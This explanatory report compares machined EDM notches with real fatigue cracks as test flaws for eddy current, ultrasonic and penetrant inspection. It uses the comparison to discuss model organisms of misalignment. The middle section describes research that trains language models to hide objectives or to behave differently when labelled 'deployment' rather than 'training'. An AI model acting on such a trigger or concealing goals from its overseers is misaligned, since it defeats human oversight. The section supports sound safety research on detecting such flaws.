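# Machined notches and real fatigue cracks, planted and natural flaws in neural networks: how well do artificial flaws test an inspection method?

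## Why are inspection methods tested on flaws that someone made?

Nondestructive testing is the search for damage in a part without cutting the part open. Before airlines, air forces and nuclear operators can depend on a method, someone has to find out how often it misses flaws. That takes parts with flaws whose position and size the testers already know. The cheapest way to get such parts is to make the flaws on purpose, so many trials use these planted flaws. The flaws that break machinery are natural flaws, which arise unintentionally in service.

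Researchers who inspect neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, do something similar. They deliberately train an unwanted behaviour into a network and then check whether their tools find it. The analogy between the two practices fails in places, but they share a weakness that has long worried metal inspectors, that an instrument may respond differently to a planted flaw than to a natural one.

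### Cracks and the instruments that look for them

A fatigue crack grows in metal under repeated loading, even when each load is far too small to break the part. Each loading cycle lengthens the crack a little, and its faces usually stay nearly touching. Aircraft go through such cycles at every take-off and landing, and according to *A Study of the Automated Eddy Current Detection of Cracks*, fatigue is the most important source of damage in anything under cyclic load. The repeated stress comes from bending in a wing and, in reactor piping, from changes in water temperature that make the metal expand and shrink.

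A short crack does little harm, and engineers plan for some to exist. Inspectors must find each one before it reaches its critical size, at which the part can no longer carry its load. *Fatigue Crack Propagation Estimation Based on Direct Strain Measurement*, a study of a full-scale fatigue test, uses about 4.74 mm as the detectable length for a surface crack in a flat element. Inspection is useful only while a crack is between that length and the critical one. If the true detectable length is greater than the engineers assumed, inspectors have less time to find the crack than the maintenance schedule allows for, and it can grow from detectable to critical between two inspections.

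This report refers throughout to two methods, eddy current and ultrasonic inspection. In eddy current inspection, a coil carrying alternating current induces loops of current in nearby metal. A crack diverts these currents, which changes the coil's electrical impedance, and the instrument displays the change. The method works on conductors and mostly near the surface. In ultrasonic inspection, a probe sends a pulse of high-frequency sound into the part and records the echoes. A crack reflects some of the sound, and the delay of the echo gives the crack's distance from the probe.

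Either way, the inspection produces a signal, which an inspector or a computer compares with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cracks but raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. In *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) insist that two methods can be compared only at the same false alarm rate.

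### Probability of detection

Cracks of the same length give different signals because their shapes and faces differ and because measurement is noisy. An inspection method therefore has no single smallest crack size that it can find. Engineers instead plot the probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a flaw, against the flaw's size.

To get the curve, they inspect a set of flaws of known size *a* and record the signal from each, written *â* and pronounced "a-hat". On logarithmic scales the points often scatter around a straight line:

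ln *â* = β₀ + β₁ ln *a* + random error

Here β₀ is the line's intercept, β₁ its slope, and the error has a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation *s*. A flaw counts as found when *â* exceeds the threshold *T*. The chance of that, for a flaw of size *a*, works out as

POD(*a*) = Φ((ln *a* − μ)/σ), where μ = (ln *T* − β₀)/β₁ and σ = *s*/β₁

The symbol Φ stands for the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. *Efficient Model Assisted Probability of Detection Estimations in Eddy Current NDT* gives the formula in this form. The parameter μ sets the curve's position along the size axis, and σ sets how gradually it rises. A higher threshold raises μ and shifts the whole curve towards larger flaws, while more scatter in the signals flattens the curve.

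The formula assumes that the line is straight and the scatter is even, and neither is guaranteed. According to AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design*, the US Air Force still chose it because, in a 1981 comparison, this curve fitted inspection data as well as or better than eight alternatives. Where inspectors report only "found" or "not found", statisticians can fit the same curve directly to the hits and misses.

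Three flaw sizes summarise the curve. The inspection finds flaws of size a50 = e^μ half the time and flaws of size a90 = e^(μ + 1.28σ) nine times in ten. Engineers estimate a90 from a limited number of flaws, and a different batch would give a different estimate. They therefore also quote an upper bound, a90/95, calculated so that it would exceed the true a90 in 95 out of 100 similar trials. Designers use a90/95 as the de facto standard for what an inspection can do.

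Koshti (2017), in *Reliably Detectable Flaw Size for NDE Methods that Use Calibration*, gives a small worked example from NASA, using eddy current signals from eleven cracks in flat plates. He fitted crack size itself rather than its logarithm. The a50 was 0.028 inches (0.72 mm), the a90 was 0.041 inches and the a90/95 was 0.048 inches. The difference between the last two figures comes from statistical uncertainty, not from how well the instrument works, and testing more cracks would reduce it. For a different trial with 40 cracks, Xia and colleagues estimate that using 160 would have roughly halved the distance between the curve and its confidence bound, while leaving the curve almost unchanged.

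The margin between the best estimate and its confidence bound can decide whether a method passes. *Reliability Analysis of PAUT Based on the Round-Robin Test for Pipe Welds* describes a trial in which several teams used ultrasound to look for thermal fatigue cracks. The best estimate was that the teams had an 80 percent chance of finding a crack 4.2 mm long, which is below the 6.4 mm that the code allows. The 90 percent confidence bound on that length was 6.6 mm, which is over the limit.

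The Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), the standard American handbook on the subject, states that the aim of a trial is to find the largest crack the system can miss. The smallest crack it can find is irrelevant, because a single lucky detection doesn't keep anyone safe.

### Where the test flaws come from

A POD trial needs many flaws. The Department of Defense asks for at least 40 where the instrument gives a graded signal and at least 60 where it gives only hit or miss, plus three times as many clean sites to measure false alarms. A smaller test, for a single crack size, requires the inspector to find 29 cracks out of 29. If the true probability of detection were only 0.9, the inspector would find all 29 less than 5 percent of the time. But one miss raises the requirement to 45 out of 46, and even a perfect score applies only to the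 crack size tested.

Parts that cracked in service would be ideal, but they are hard to get. A trial for aero engines would need a large number of failed components with cracks just starting in them, according to *Generation of POD curves in the absence of service-induced cracked components*. Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, add that samples from nuclear plants can be radioactively contaminated, and that realistic mock-ups are costly, slow to make and usually suit only one inspection case. They had three cracks in one steel pipe, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep, so they used software to copy, rescale and move the recorded signals until they had 20,000 variations.

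The full size of a natural crack is also uncertain. A microscope shows the crack's length at the surface, but to learn its depth and shape for certain, a technician has to break the specimen apart along the crack, and the specimen can't be used for inspection tests after that.

Laboratories can deliberately grow fatigue cracks. Under the Department of Defense's procedure, a technician cuts a small starter notch, loads the specimen between 10,000 and 50,000 times until a crack of the right length has grown from it, and machines the notch away. More loading then reopens any crack that smeared metal has covered. The resulting flaw is a real crack, even though the testers planted it. A table of reference standards in *T.O. 33B-1-1*, a US military inspection manual, lists high cost and poor control over size as drawbacks of induced fatigue cracks, and limits their use to critical applications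 that justify the expense.

That leaves the EDM notch, a narrow slot cut by electrical discharge machining. The machinist lowers a thin electrode towards the metal in a bath of insulating fluid. Sparks jump the gap, and each one melts and vaporises a speck of metal. The electrode sinks as the metal is removed, leaving a slot with the same outline as the electrode but slightly wider. The machinist chooses the slot's length, depth and position, and can cut the same slot again in a part of almost any shape. UniWest's *Fundamentals of EDM Notch Specification* (2026) is a guide to ordering EDM notches, mainly for people who need reference standards for eddy current testing.

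Koshti shows that inspectors ordinarily set the sensitivity of their instruments on notches and then look for cracks. For welded tubing, he considers cracks of known size too expensive or impractical to make, so notches are the only practical choice.

A notch is a gap filled with air, while the faces of a crack can press together and let sound or current across. *Discussion of Open Issues on Cracks Versus Notches* (Thompson, Forsyth and Lindgren, 2007) describes this and several other differences. A notch also resembles a crack less as it widens, according to *T.O. 33B-1-1*. In the aero-engine study, the minimum width for an EDM notch is about 0.3 mm. The Department of Defense sensibly says that EDM notches may be enough to check that a scan covers the whole part, but are insufficient for judging how the system responds to actual fatigue flaws.

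### Networks with a known flaw

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It has billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a computer runs large amounts of text through the network and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Programmers don't write the resulting behaviour, and they can't work it out just by examining the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, for instance to make it answer questions like an assistant. Narrow fine-tuning uses data about only one subject or behaviour.

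Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Interpretability is the attempt to work out from the weights and activations what a network is computing and why. Researchers in this field have built activation-reading tools, which turn activations into words or labels that a person or another model can read. They hope such a tool could expose a goal that a model's written answers conceal.

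It is hard to know whether an inspection tool has correctly found a flaw in a neural network. If the tool reports a hidden objective, a goal that the model pursues and has been trained not to reveal, there may be nothing to check the report against. If it reports nothing, the model may be sound or the tool may have missed a flaw. A metallurgist can check by breaking the part open, but an interpretability researcher already has access to every number in the network and may still not know whether the flaw is there. Researchers can get around this by testing the tool on a model whose flaw is known because someone trained it in.

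A model organism is a neural network that researchers deliberately train to show a particular unwanted behaviour so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for people. Evan Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued for building them in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (August 2023). "Misalignment" means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend. They worried most about models that behave well in training and then do something else in use, and they conceded that almost no strong evidence of such failures existed. The shortage was worse than in metal inspection, where cracked parts are rare but known to occur. In a 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger described two later experiments as part of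 the same agenda.

The proposal turns on a trade-off. Researchers can aim for an existence proof, a demonstration that a failure is possible at all, or they can study how it arises naturally in a realistic setting. Hubinger and his co-authors describe four degrees of realism:

1. The model can do the bad thing when someone explicitly trains or prompts it to.
2. The behaviour appears by itself, in a training set-up that makes it likely.
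3. It appears under fairly normal training.
4. It appears even though the developers designed the training to discourage it.

One of their suggested experiments starts at the bottom of this list. The researchers instruct a model to tell users that the AI hates them, while training it to give helpful and harmless answers. A label marks each input as "training" or "deployment", and the model gets a private space to reason in. After training, the researchers switch the label to "deployment" and see whether the model gives the hostile message. If it does, they take away some of the help. They might remove the instruction and train its effect into the weights, or drop the label and leave the model to infer from the input whether it is still in training. The amount of help needed to produce the failure is a rough measure of how far off the natural version is.

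Public discussion tends to leave out these differences of degree. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reminds readers that many of the most alarming reports, of models lying or blackmailing people, come from experiments that researchers staged.

For someone testing a tool, the flaws at the bottom of the list are the most convenient, because a behaviour that someone trained in is available on demand, like a notch. A behaviour that emerged despite the developers' efforts is the closest equivalent to a crack from service, but nobody can produce one on demand. The proposal recommends model organisms as a testbed for interpretability, but it acknowledges "a real risk" that the mechanism producing misalignment in a model organism differs from the one that produces it in practice, so a remedy that works on the first may not work on the second. It therefore suggests planting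 flaws in many different ways and looking for explanations that hold across all of them. This is reasonable if the natural flaw resembles at least one of the planted ones, but in 2023 there were hardly any natural flaws to compare them with.

The analogy with metal is also incomplete here, because a hidden objective has no length or depth, and it is far from obvious what should replace them. A POD curve plots the probability of detection against flaw size, and the Department of Defense wants size defined so that flaws of equal size give similar signals, which is difficult even for corrosion.

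Still, both fields need to know whether success on made flaws predicts success on the flaws that matter. The Department of Defense warns that a trial on unrepresentative cracks may be "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy". Good methods get rejected and sound parts get scrapped when the trial is too difficult. If it is too easy, the a90/95 comes out too small, and the inspection can miss larger cracks than anyone planned for.

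## Why does a notch give a different signal from a crack of the same size?

A machinist can match a notch to a crack in length and depth, but not in width. According to UniWest, an EDM notch is typically 0.076 to 0.127 mm (0.003 to 0.005 inches) wide. Lahdenperä (2015), in *Sizing of fatigue cracks using different eddy current techniques and simulation*, examined two mechanical fatigue cracks in stainless steel that were about 2 and 3.5 micrometres wide, so a typical notch is some 20 to 60 times wider. Machinists can't easily make notches much narrower, because the usual electrode is 0.051 mm thick and cuts a slot wider than itself. Electrodes half as thick exist, but they bend during the cut and can leave a deformed notch that ruins the part.

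A notch and a real crack differ in more than width. To separate the differences, Thompson and colleagues compare both with an imaginary ideal crack of the same length and depth, which has zero width and perfectly smooth faces that let nothing across. A notch differs from this ideal crack in width. A real crack differs from it because its faces are rough, sometimes branched, and touch in places, with oxide and debris between them. The distinction is useful because a computer can calculate the effect of width from basic physics, while the effect of rough and touching faces depends on how the particular crack grew.

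### Why the faces touch

The faces of a fatigue crack press together even when nothing is squeezing the part, an effect called crack closure. Each time the load peaks, the metal at the crack's tip stretches permanently. As the crack grows through this metal, it leaves a stretched layer along both faces. The rest of the part stretches only elastically, so it springs back as the load falls and presses the two layers together before the load reaches zero. Wolf Elber, who discovered this around 1970, found that cracks in one aluminium alloy were fully open only while the load was above about half its maximum.

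Oxide filling the gap can also close a crack, and so can rough crack faces. According to LTH's *Chapter 14. Retardation and transients in fatigue*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University, a crack becomes jagged when the load is barely enough to make it grow. Its faces also shift sideways, so the peaks on one no longer fit the valleys on the other and the faces touch early. Larger grains in the metal make the faces rougher.

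The faces of a crack usually touch only at their high points, with gaps between them. Residual stress, which remains in the metal after manufacture or heavy loading, can press the faces together harder in some places than in others. Not every crack is tight. Lahdenperä also examined a thermal fatigue crack about 60 micrometres wide, nearly as wide as a narrow notch, and considers that width realistic for a service crack of its size.

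### What width does to eddy currents

Eddy currents are strongest at the surface and fade with depth. The usual measure of this is the skin depth δ, at which the current has fallen to 37 percent of its surface value. Rosell (2012), in *Finite Element Modelling of Eddy Current Non-Destructive Evaluation in Probability of Detection*, gives a formula equivalent to

δ = 1/√(π*f*μσ)

where *f* is the frequency of the current in the coil, σ is the metal's conductivity and μ is its magnetic permeability, a measure of how readily it magnetises. (These are not the μ and σ of the POD curve.) A higher frequency or a better conductor confines the currents to a thinner layer.

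Any crack, however narrow, forces the currents to flow around its ends and beneath it. A notch does this too, but it also replaces metal with air, which changes the coil's impedance in two ways. The magnetic field in the air stores extra energy, which raises the reactance, the part of the impedance that comes from energy stored and returned. The currents also have less metal to heat, which lowers the resistance, the part that comes from energy lost as heat.

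Lifting the coil slightly off the surface has much the same effect, again because it puts more air in the field. Inspectors call this lift-off, and it is a nuisance because an unsteady hand can cause it. The instrument plots resistance against reactance, so inspectors often rotate the plot until lift-off moves the point sideways, then look for cracks in the vertical movement. Using only the vertical movement also removes most of the effect of a notch's width.

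Thompson and colleagues calculated how a flaw's width affects the signal, using a flaw 1 mm long and 0.5 mm deep in a plate of Inconel 600, a nickel alloy, and a coil running at 100 kHz. Widening the flaw from zero to 0.1 mm raised the total amplitude of the signal by about 20 percent but hardly changed the vertical part.

The type of coil matters partly because inspectors read the signals differently. An absolute coil measures the impedance at one place. If the inspector reads only the vertical part of the signal, a notch and an ideal crack often give similar readings, and the crack can even give the larger one. This is probably because the air in the notch moves the impedance point not quite sideways. The small vertical part of that movement can add to the signal from the current's detour around the flaw or subtract from it, depending on the set-up.

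A differential probe measures the difference between the signals from two neighbouring coils. Thompson and colleagues take its response to be the magnitude of the impedance change, which includes the sideways part. By this measure, the notch gives a significantly larger signal than the ideal crack.

Notches are not safe substitutes for real cracks even with an absolute coil. Camerini, Campos and colleagues used an absolute pencil probe, a slim probe for small areas, and found a significant difference between notches and fatigue cracks. The cracks were real, with whatever roughness and contact between their faces they had.

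Beissner (1994), in *Slots vs. cracks in eddy current NDE*, compared the calculated signal of an open slot with that of a closed one, which represents a crack. In non-magnetic metal, the ratio between the two signals rises almost linearly with the slot's width measured in skin depths, so it depends on the test frequency. The slot's length and proportions have little influence. In strongly magnetic metals, closing the slot makes no significant difference to the signal.

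### The Iowa State experiments

By the early 1990s many researchers argued that notches give larger eddy current signals than fatigue cracks, as Ross and Lord (1992) note in *Eddy Current Crack Signals in Small Diameter Tubing*. Much of the evidence came from probes on flat blocks. One rule of thumb is that a fatigue crack can give 60 percent of the signal of a rectangular notch of similar size.

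Nakagawa, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Study of the Effects of EDM Notch Width on Eddy Current Signal*, investigated how much of this difference comes from width. They put twelve notches in a titanium alloy, Ti-6246, and twelve in a nickel alloy, IN-100, both poor conductors. In each metal, six notches were 0.51 mm long and 0.25 mm deep, and six were 0.76 mm long and 0.38 mm deep. Each set of six had three rectangular and three semicircular notches, in widths of 0.127, 0.076 and 0.025 mm. They scanned all the notches with absolute and differential pencil probes at several frequencies, and used a numerical model for a notch of zero width, which nobody can machine.

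*Investigation of the effects of notch width on eddy current response* (Larson, Lo and Nakagawa, 2009) reports that, in low-conductivity metals at 2 MHz, the signal fell by 25 to 42 percent from the widest rectangular notch to a theoretical notch of zero width. An ideal crack would therefore give 58 to 75 percent of the widest notch's signal. The 60 percent rule is near the low end of that range, so it could be roughly right even for cracks whose faces never touch.

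However, some of the reduction comes from shape. Larson and colleagues describe the zero-width flaw as semi-elliptical, and a semi-ellipse has 21 percent less area than a rectangle of the same length and depth. The comparison is sensible for predicting a crack's signal, since fatigue cracks are often close to semi-elliptical. But because of this difference in shape, even an extremely thin rectangular notch would probably give too large a signal.

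For aluminium, Larson and colleagues put the difference in signal between the widest notches and zero width at about 50 percent. Skin depth helps to explain why this difference is larger than in the titanium and nickel alloys. Aluminium conducts 30 to 50 times better, so at 2 MHz its skin depth is only about 0.07 mm, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 mm in the others. A notch 0.127 mm wide is therefore nearly two skin depths across in aluminium, but only about a third of one in titanium or nickel.

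Beissner's straight line would predict an even bigger contrast between the metals. But the theory behind it assumes a skin depth much smaller than the flaw, which is false for these small notches in titanium, so the line predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. Larson and colleagues also point out that 2 MHz is unusually high for inspecting aluminium. At more typical frequencies the skin depth is greater, so the width of the notch should matter less.

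Larson and Nakagawa (2009), in *Studies on EC Inspection and Modeling toward MAPOD Applications*, went on to compare notches with real fatigue cracks, using a 2 MHz differential probe. The cracks were in bars of aluminium, titanium and Inconel 718. Technicians had grown them by repeatedly bending the bars to 80 percent of the stress at which the metal yields, and had then ground away the starter notches. The results differed by metal:

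- In aluminium, most cracks gave about the signal expected of a zero-width notch. This was roughly 50 percent below the 0.127 mm notches and 35 percent below the 0.076 mm ones.
- In Inconel, some cracks agreed fairly well with the zero-width calculation. The main outlier came into line when the researchers applied a small tensile load.
- In titanium, every crack gave a smaller signal than the calculation predicted, and it took a larger tensile load to bring them closer.

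The baseline for aluminium is less certain than the other two. The numerical model underestimated the effect of notch width in aluminium, so Larson and Nakagawa instead drew a straight line through the notch measurements and extended it to zero width.

These differences are large enough to affect which parts pass. *Comparison of Signal Response Between EDM Notch and Cracks in Eddy-Current Testing* (Kane and Koshti, 2008) describes a common rule that inspectors count a signal as a defect if it is more than half as large as the calibration notch's. Going by the 2 MHz results for aluminium, a crack as long and deep as a 0.127 mm wide notch would be at the limit, and about half of such cracks might pass as sound. With a 0.076 mm notch, the same crack would comfortably exceed the limit. Both widths are within UniWest's normal range, so the machinist's choice of width can determine whether a cracked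 part passes.

### Contact, oxide and branches

Electrical contact between the crack faces can explain the weak signals from the titanium cracks. Where the faces touch, some current crosses the crack instead of going around it, so the crack disturbs the flow less and the signal shrinks. Pulling on the bar separates the faces and brings the signal back up. Width can't explain the weak signals, because they were below those of a flaw with no width.

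When Larson and Nakagawa removed the tensile load, the signals in titanium and Inconel stayed near the level measured under load. They did not establish why, but perhaps some broken contacts did not form again. In aluminium, neither tension nor compression changed the signal much, possibly because an insulating oxide already covered the crack faces.

Oxide also seems to matter in titanium. Rosell and Persson (2012), in *Finite Element Modelling of Closed Cracks in Eddy Current Testing*, grew a fatigue crack in the alloy Ti-6Al-4V and measured it under different static loads. The signal depended strongly on the time since they had made the crack. They suggest that oxide had formed on the crack faces in the meantime, which makes the crack easier to detect. Oxide thus helps to close a crack mechanically while electrically insulating its faces from each other. If they are right, the signal from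 even a laboratory-grown fatigue crack changes with age, so the crack is not a fixed standard.

Branches may increase the signal by forcing the currents into extra detours. Lahdenperä estimated the depths of three cracks from their eddy current signals, using notches 60 to 440 micrometres wide and simulated notches as the reference. The estimates for the two tight, unbranched cracks were 20 to 23 percent too shallow. The estimate for the thermal fatigue crack, which had five side branches, was about right. Lahdenperä suggests that the branches made up for the crack's narrowness, but this is only a guess, because there was only one such crack and it was also much wider than the other two. The reference notches were also rectangular while the cracks were semicircular, which could explain part of the error.

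A model that treats a crack as an empty slot leaves out the contact between the crack's faces. Rosell and Persson tried four ways of representing this contact and found that a computer model could reproduce its effect on the signal. Rosell adds that a satisfactory description needs several parameters. In a comparison of a measured and a calculated probability of detection (POD) curve, the model had to include electrical contact to explain the signals from the closed cracks.

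Newer models often simplify the crack to a box of weakly conducting material. The box may be a few hundred micrometres wide, far wider than the crack, with a conductivity up to a few percent of the surrounding metal's. It only has to divert the currents much as the crack does, so it doesn't need to look like a crack.

For some steels, the box also has to be magnetic. Type 304 stainless steel is normally almost non-magnetic, but fatigue turns some of the metal near the crack into martensite, a magnetic form of steel. A notch cut by sparks has no fatigue damage around it.

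These extra properties make it harder to determine what kind of crack produced a signal. A deep crack with many contacts and a shallower one with few can give similar signals. An analyst who models the crack as an empty slot gets a more definite answer, because the model allows fewer possibilities, but that answer may be wrong.

### Ultrasound: reflection, tip echoes and closure

Sound reflects where it meets a material with a very different acoustic impedance (density multiplied by the speed of sound). Metal and air differ so much in impedance that even an air gap much thinner than a micrometre reflects nearly all of a typical ultrasonic pulse. A notch's width therefore has little effect on the main echo, although it matters a lot for eddy currents. This fits the advice in *EDM Notches*, a page by the notch manufacturer PH Tool, that notches for ultrasound normally needn't be as narrow as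 the 0.10 to 0.13 mm typical for other methods.

Contact and roughness matter much more here. Thompson and colleagues set out how each departure from a notch changes three kinds of ultrasonic measurement:

| Measurement, compared with a notch | Ideal crack | Effect of rough or irregular faces | Effect of touching faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror-like reflection from the face | Equivalent | Smaller | Smaller |
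| Echo from the tip | Different, often smaller | Different, often smaller | Different, often smaller |
| Sound passing through the flaw | Equivalent | Equivalent | Greater |

Rough faces weaken the reflection because parts of the pulse bounce off at different depths and return out of step, so they partly cancel. Touching faces weaken it because sound passes through the contacts into the metal behind. *Using Acoustic Waves for the Characterization of Closed Fatigue Cracks* (1988) explains that the contacts also scatter sound and convert some of it from one type of wave to another. Researchers can use these effects to estimate the size and spacing of the contacts.

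When sound passes the tip of a crack, the sharp edge diffracts a little of it, scattering it in many directions. Inspectors can work out the crack's depth from the arrival time of this tip echo. A notch ends in a floor instead of a sharp edge, and its echo is often stronger.

Thompson and colleagues summarise experiments on fatigue cracks in mild steel in which the tip echo was typically 50 decibels weaker than the echo from the back wall at the same distance, or about one three-hundredth of its amplitude. Even in clean metal, sizes calculated from the tip echo were typically off by about 1 mm after averaging over several probes, and single readings could be off by several millimetres. A technique that sizes notches well may therefore do much worse on cracks.

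Closure makes a crack's depth even harder to measure. In the mild steel experiments, a small compressive stress made the tip echoes undetectable. If the crack faces are tightly closed near the tip, sound can pass through that part of the crack, making it appear shallower than it is.

Compression also weakened the main reflection in those experiments, though the roughest cracks changed the least, perhaps because their mismatched peaks held the rest of the faces apart. Ibrahim writes in *The Influence of Stress on the Detectability of Fatigue Cracks using Ultrasonics* that compressive stress can make a fatigue crack very difficult or even impossible to detect. Yet according to *Ultrasonic detectability of potentially closed cracks from cold-worked holes under loaded conditions*, people validating ultrasonic methods often assume that cracks reflect as much sound as notches.

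Cracks in service may also contain water or oil, while a test notch is usually dry. The liquid's effect on the reflection depends on the angle of the beam. Shear waves make the metal vibrate across their direction of travel. In the mild steel experiments, liquid slightly increased the reflection of these waves at 20 degrees from the perpendicular and modestly reduced it at 45 degrees. A considerable reduction is likely at 30 degrees.

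### Can an open slot test penetrants or frictional heating?

In liquid penetrant inspection, a technician coats the part with a dye, usually fluorescent, and waits for it to seep into any cracks that reach the surface. The technician then washes off the excess and applies a developer, which draws the remaining dye back out to mark the cracks.

The dye enters mainly by capillary action, and the width of the opening affects how strongly. Larson (2002), in *Study of the Factors Affecting the Sensitivity of Liquid Penetrant Inspections*, gives the pressure that draws liquid into a round hole as

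*p* = 2γ cos θ / *r*

where γ is the liquid's surface tension, θ is the angle at which it meets the metal, and *r* is the radius of the hole. Cracks aren't round, but the same relationship holds, so halving the opening doubles the pressure. The pull into a crack 2 micrometres wide is about fifty times stronger than into a slot 0.1 mm wide. But the slot holds about fifty times more dye for the same length and depth, so there is far more to see afterwards.

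An open slot can therefore show that dye, wash and developer are working, but it is a poor test of whether the process can find a tight crack. Oxide and debris add to the difference because they can keep dye out of a crack, while a clean slot stays open. The oxide that makes a titanium crack easier to find with eddy currents might make it harder to find with dye.

The Department of Defense's handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), describes a "starburst" panel with artificial defects, which technicians use for periodic checks on a penetrant system. The panel can show that the system has lost sensitivity since an earlier check. To grade penetrants, however, the US Air Force uses small fatigue cracks in titanium and Inconel specimens. According to Larson, its laboratory measures the brightness of the marks and assigns each product to one of five sensitivity levels. NASA also grew 46 cracks in aluminium,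 0.23 to 2.4 mm long, for POD tests of penetrant inspection.

Narrower notches might reduce the problem. PH Tool's *EDM Nano Notches* states that conventional notches are no longer sufficient for the most demanding penetrant and eddy current work. PH Tool has a commercial interest in that view, since it sells notches as narrow as 15 micrometres, but the physics supports it. Even 15-micrometre notches are four to seven times wider than the tight cracks Lahdenperä measured, and their faces still don't touch.

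In inspection by frictional heating, a technician vibrates the part so that the faces of a crack rub together, and an infrared camera detects the warm spot. The faces of an open notch don't touch, so the notch produces no frictional heat, however long or deep it is. The method would therefore fail a trial on notches even if it could find every closed crack in the part.

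## How large is the difference in practice, and does it always run the same way?

Laboratory comparisons of notches and cracks mostly use bare bars and plates, where the probe can touch the flawed surface. Cracks in an aircraft are often harder to reach. In a lap joint, where overlapping sheets of fuselage skin are riveted together, a crack can start on a hidden face and grow for years beside a rivet. The signal then depends on the rivet, the other sheets and the sealant between them, as well as on the crack. *NDT Comparison of In-service Cracks, Manufactured Cracks and EDM Notches* (Piotrowski and Bode, 2006) compared notches with cracks in such joints and found that the size of the difference depended heavily on the probe.

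### A retired Boeing 727

Their natural cracks came from a Boeing 727 that Delta Air Lines flew from 1974 to 1998. It had made 59,497 flights, close to its design goal of 60,000, according to Bakuckas and Carter's *Destructive Evaluation and Extended Fatigue Testing of Retired Aircraft Fuselage Structure*. It left service before the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to look for and repair hidden cracks in the lap joints of 727s, so the cracks were still there.

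Technicians inspected the joints on the aircraft in the Californian desert, then cut out eleven sections of about 2.4 by 3.7 metres and inspected them again indoors. They then began to take sections apart, sawing out a small square of metal around each fastener, locating the cracks under a microscope, removing the fastener, and softening the sealant to prise the layers apart. Next, they machined a slot towards the crack, stopping 1.3 mm short of its tip, chilled the piece in liquid nitrogen and snapped it with pliers to expose the crack's faces.

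The dissection gave the true crack sizes for judging each inspection. Bode and Piotrowski (2006), in *Reliability of Emerging NDI for Widespread Fatigue Damage Detection*, count 422 cracks at 270 fastener sites. Most started at the corner where the rivet hole meets the hidden face, and they were roughly semi-elliptical, with the longer side along that face.

Piotrowski and Bode compared these cracks with three other kinds of flaw. The first was service cracks in reassembled joints, where technicians had riveted a cracked lower skin from an aircraft to a new upper one. The second was fatigue cracks that a laboratory had grown from starter notches and then built into imitation lap joints. The third was EDM notches in the standards that inspectors use to set up their instruments.

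### Four equivalents for one notch

They used four eddy current methods. Inspectors hold the medium-frequency pencil probe against the skin from inside the fuselage. The sliding probe works from outside at a lower frequency, which lets the currents reach deeper layers. Rivet Check, also a low-frequency method, rotates a probe around the rivet head. The remote field probe also rotates and is built for deep penetration.

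For each method, Piotrowski and Bode worked out how long a natural crack must be to give the same signal as a notch 0.1 inches (2.5 mm) long. The table also lists the thicknesses of the sheets in each joint, in inches (0.040 inches is about 1 mm).

| Method | Natural crack with the same signal as a 0.1 inch notch | Sheets around the notch | Sheets around the crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-frequency pencil probe | 0.110 inches (2.8 mm) | 0.040 / 0.040 | 0.040 / 0.020 / 0.040 |
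| Low-frequency sliding probe | 0.225 inches (5.7 mm) | 0.080 / 0.040 | 0.040 / 0.020 / 0.040 |
| Rivet Check rotating probe | 0.240 inches (6.1 mm) | 0.040 / 0.020 / 0.040 | 0.040 / 0.020 / 0.040 |
| Remote field | 0.080 inches (2.0 mm), in reassembled joints | 0.040 / 0.020 / 0.040 | 0.071 / 0.040 |

An inspector who assumed that a crack gives the same signal as a notch of the same length would be off by only 10 percent with the pencil probe. With the sliding probe or Rivet Check, a crack would have to be more than twice as long as the notch to give the same signal. With remote field, a crack shorter than the notch gives the same signal, so the error runs in the opposite direction and no single correction could cover all four methods.

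Piotrowski and Bode conclude that notches can simulate natural flaws reasonably well in certain situations. Inspection with a pencil probe is presumably one of them. The probe works from the side nearest the cracked skin, so there is little metal and no rivet head between it and the crack.

The sliding probe is still attractive to airlines because it works from outside and takes only five to ten seconds. On the 727's own cracks, its a90, the crack length it finds nine times in ten, was 0.286 inches, compared with 0.071 inches for the pencil probe. Overstating what the sliding probe can do would therefore be a serious mistake.

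### How far can the layers explain it?

Three of the four comparisons in the table changed the joint as well as the flaw, so some of the measured difference could come from the thickness of the sheets.

The notches for Rivet Check were in the same arrangement of sheets as the aircraft's cracks, so mismatched sheets can't have caused that method's error, which was the largest of the four.

The sliding probe's notches were under 0.080 inches of aluminium. If the aircraft's cracks were in the innermost sheet, they were under only 0.060 inches. Extra metal normally weakens the signal from a flaw beneath it, so this mismatch should have weakened the notch signals. If the joints had matched, the difference between notches and cracks might have been even larger.

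The same reasoning applies to remote field, where the cracks gave stronger signals than the notches even though they lay under more metal (0.071 inches, against 0.060). But the reassembled joints also had new fasteners, and replacing the rivets could have changed how tightly the crack faces press together. Bode and Piotrowski consider reassembled joints a reasonable approximation to the aircraft. This seems right for the sliding probe, because the better inspectors had an a90 of 0.220 to 0.300 inches on reassembled joints, a range that includes the figure from the aircraft. There is no similar comparison for remote field, so its reversed error is the least certain of the four results.

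The width of the notch is small compared with the skin depth, so it probably explains little of the difference for the low-frequency methods. Contact between the crack faces and the difference in shape could matter more. Piotrowski and Bode also note that the sliding probe is sensitive to a crack's direction. A machinist can cut every notch in the best direction for the probe, but the direction of a natural crack depends on the stress.

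### Natural cracks vary more

The figures in the table are averages. Signals from natural cracks varied widely around their average, while those from notches and laboratory-grown cracks stayed close together. Piotrowski and Bode attribute this to natural cracks growing in very different ways, whereas notches and laboratory-grown cracks are made by tightly controlled processes. A natural crack 0.225 inches long may therefore give a signal well above or below that of the 0.1 inch notch.

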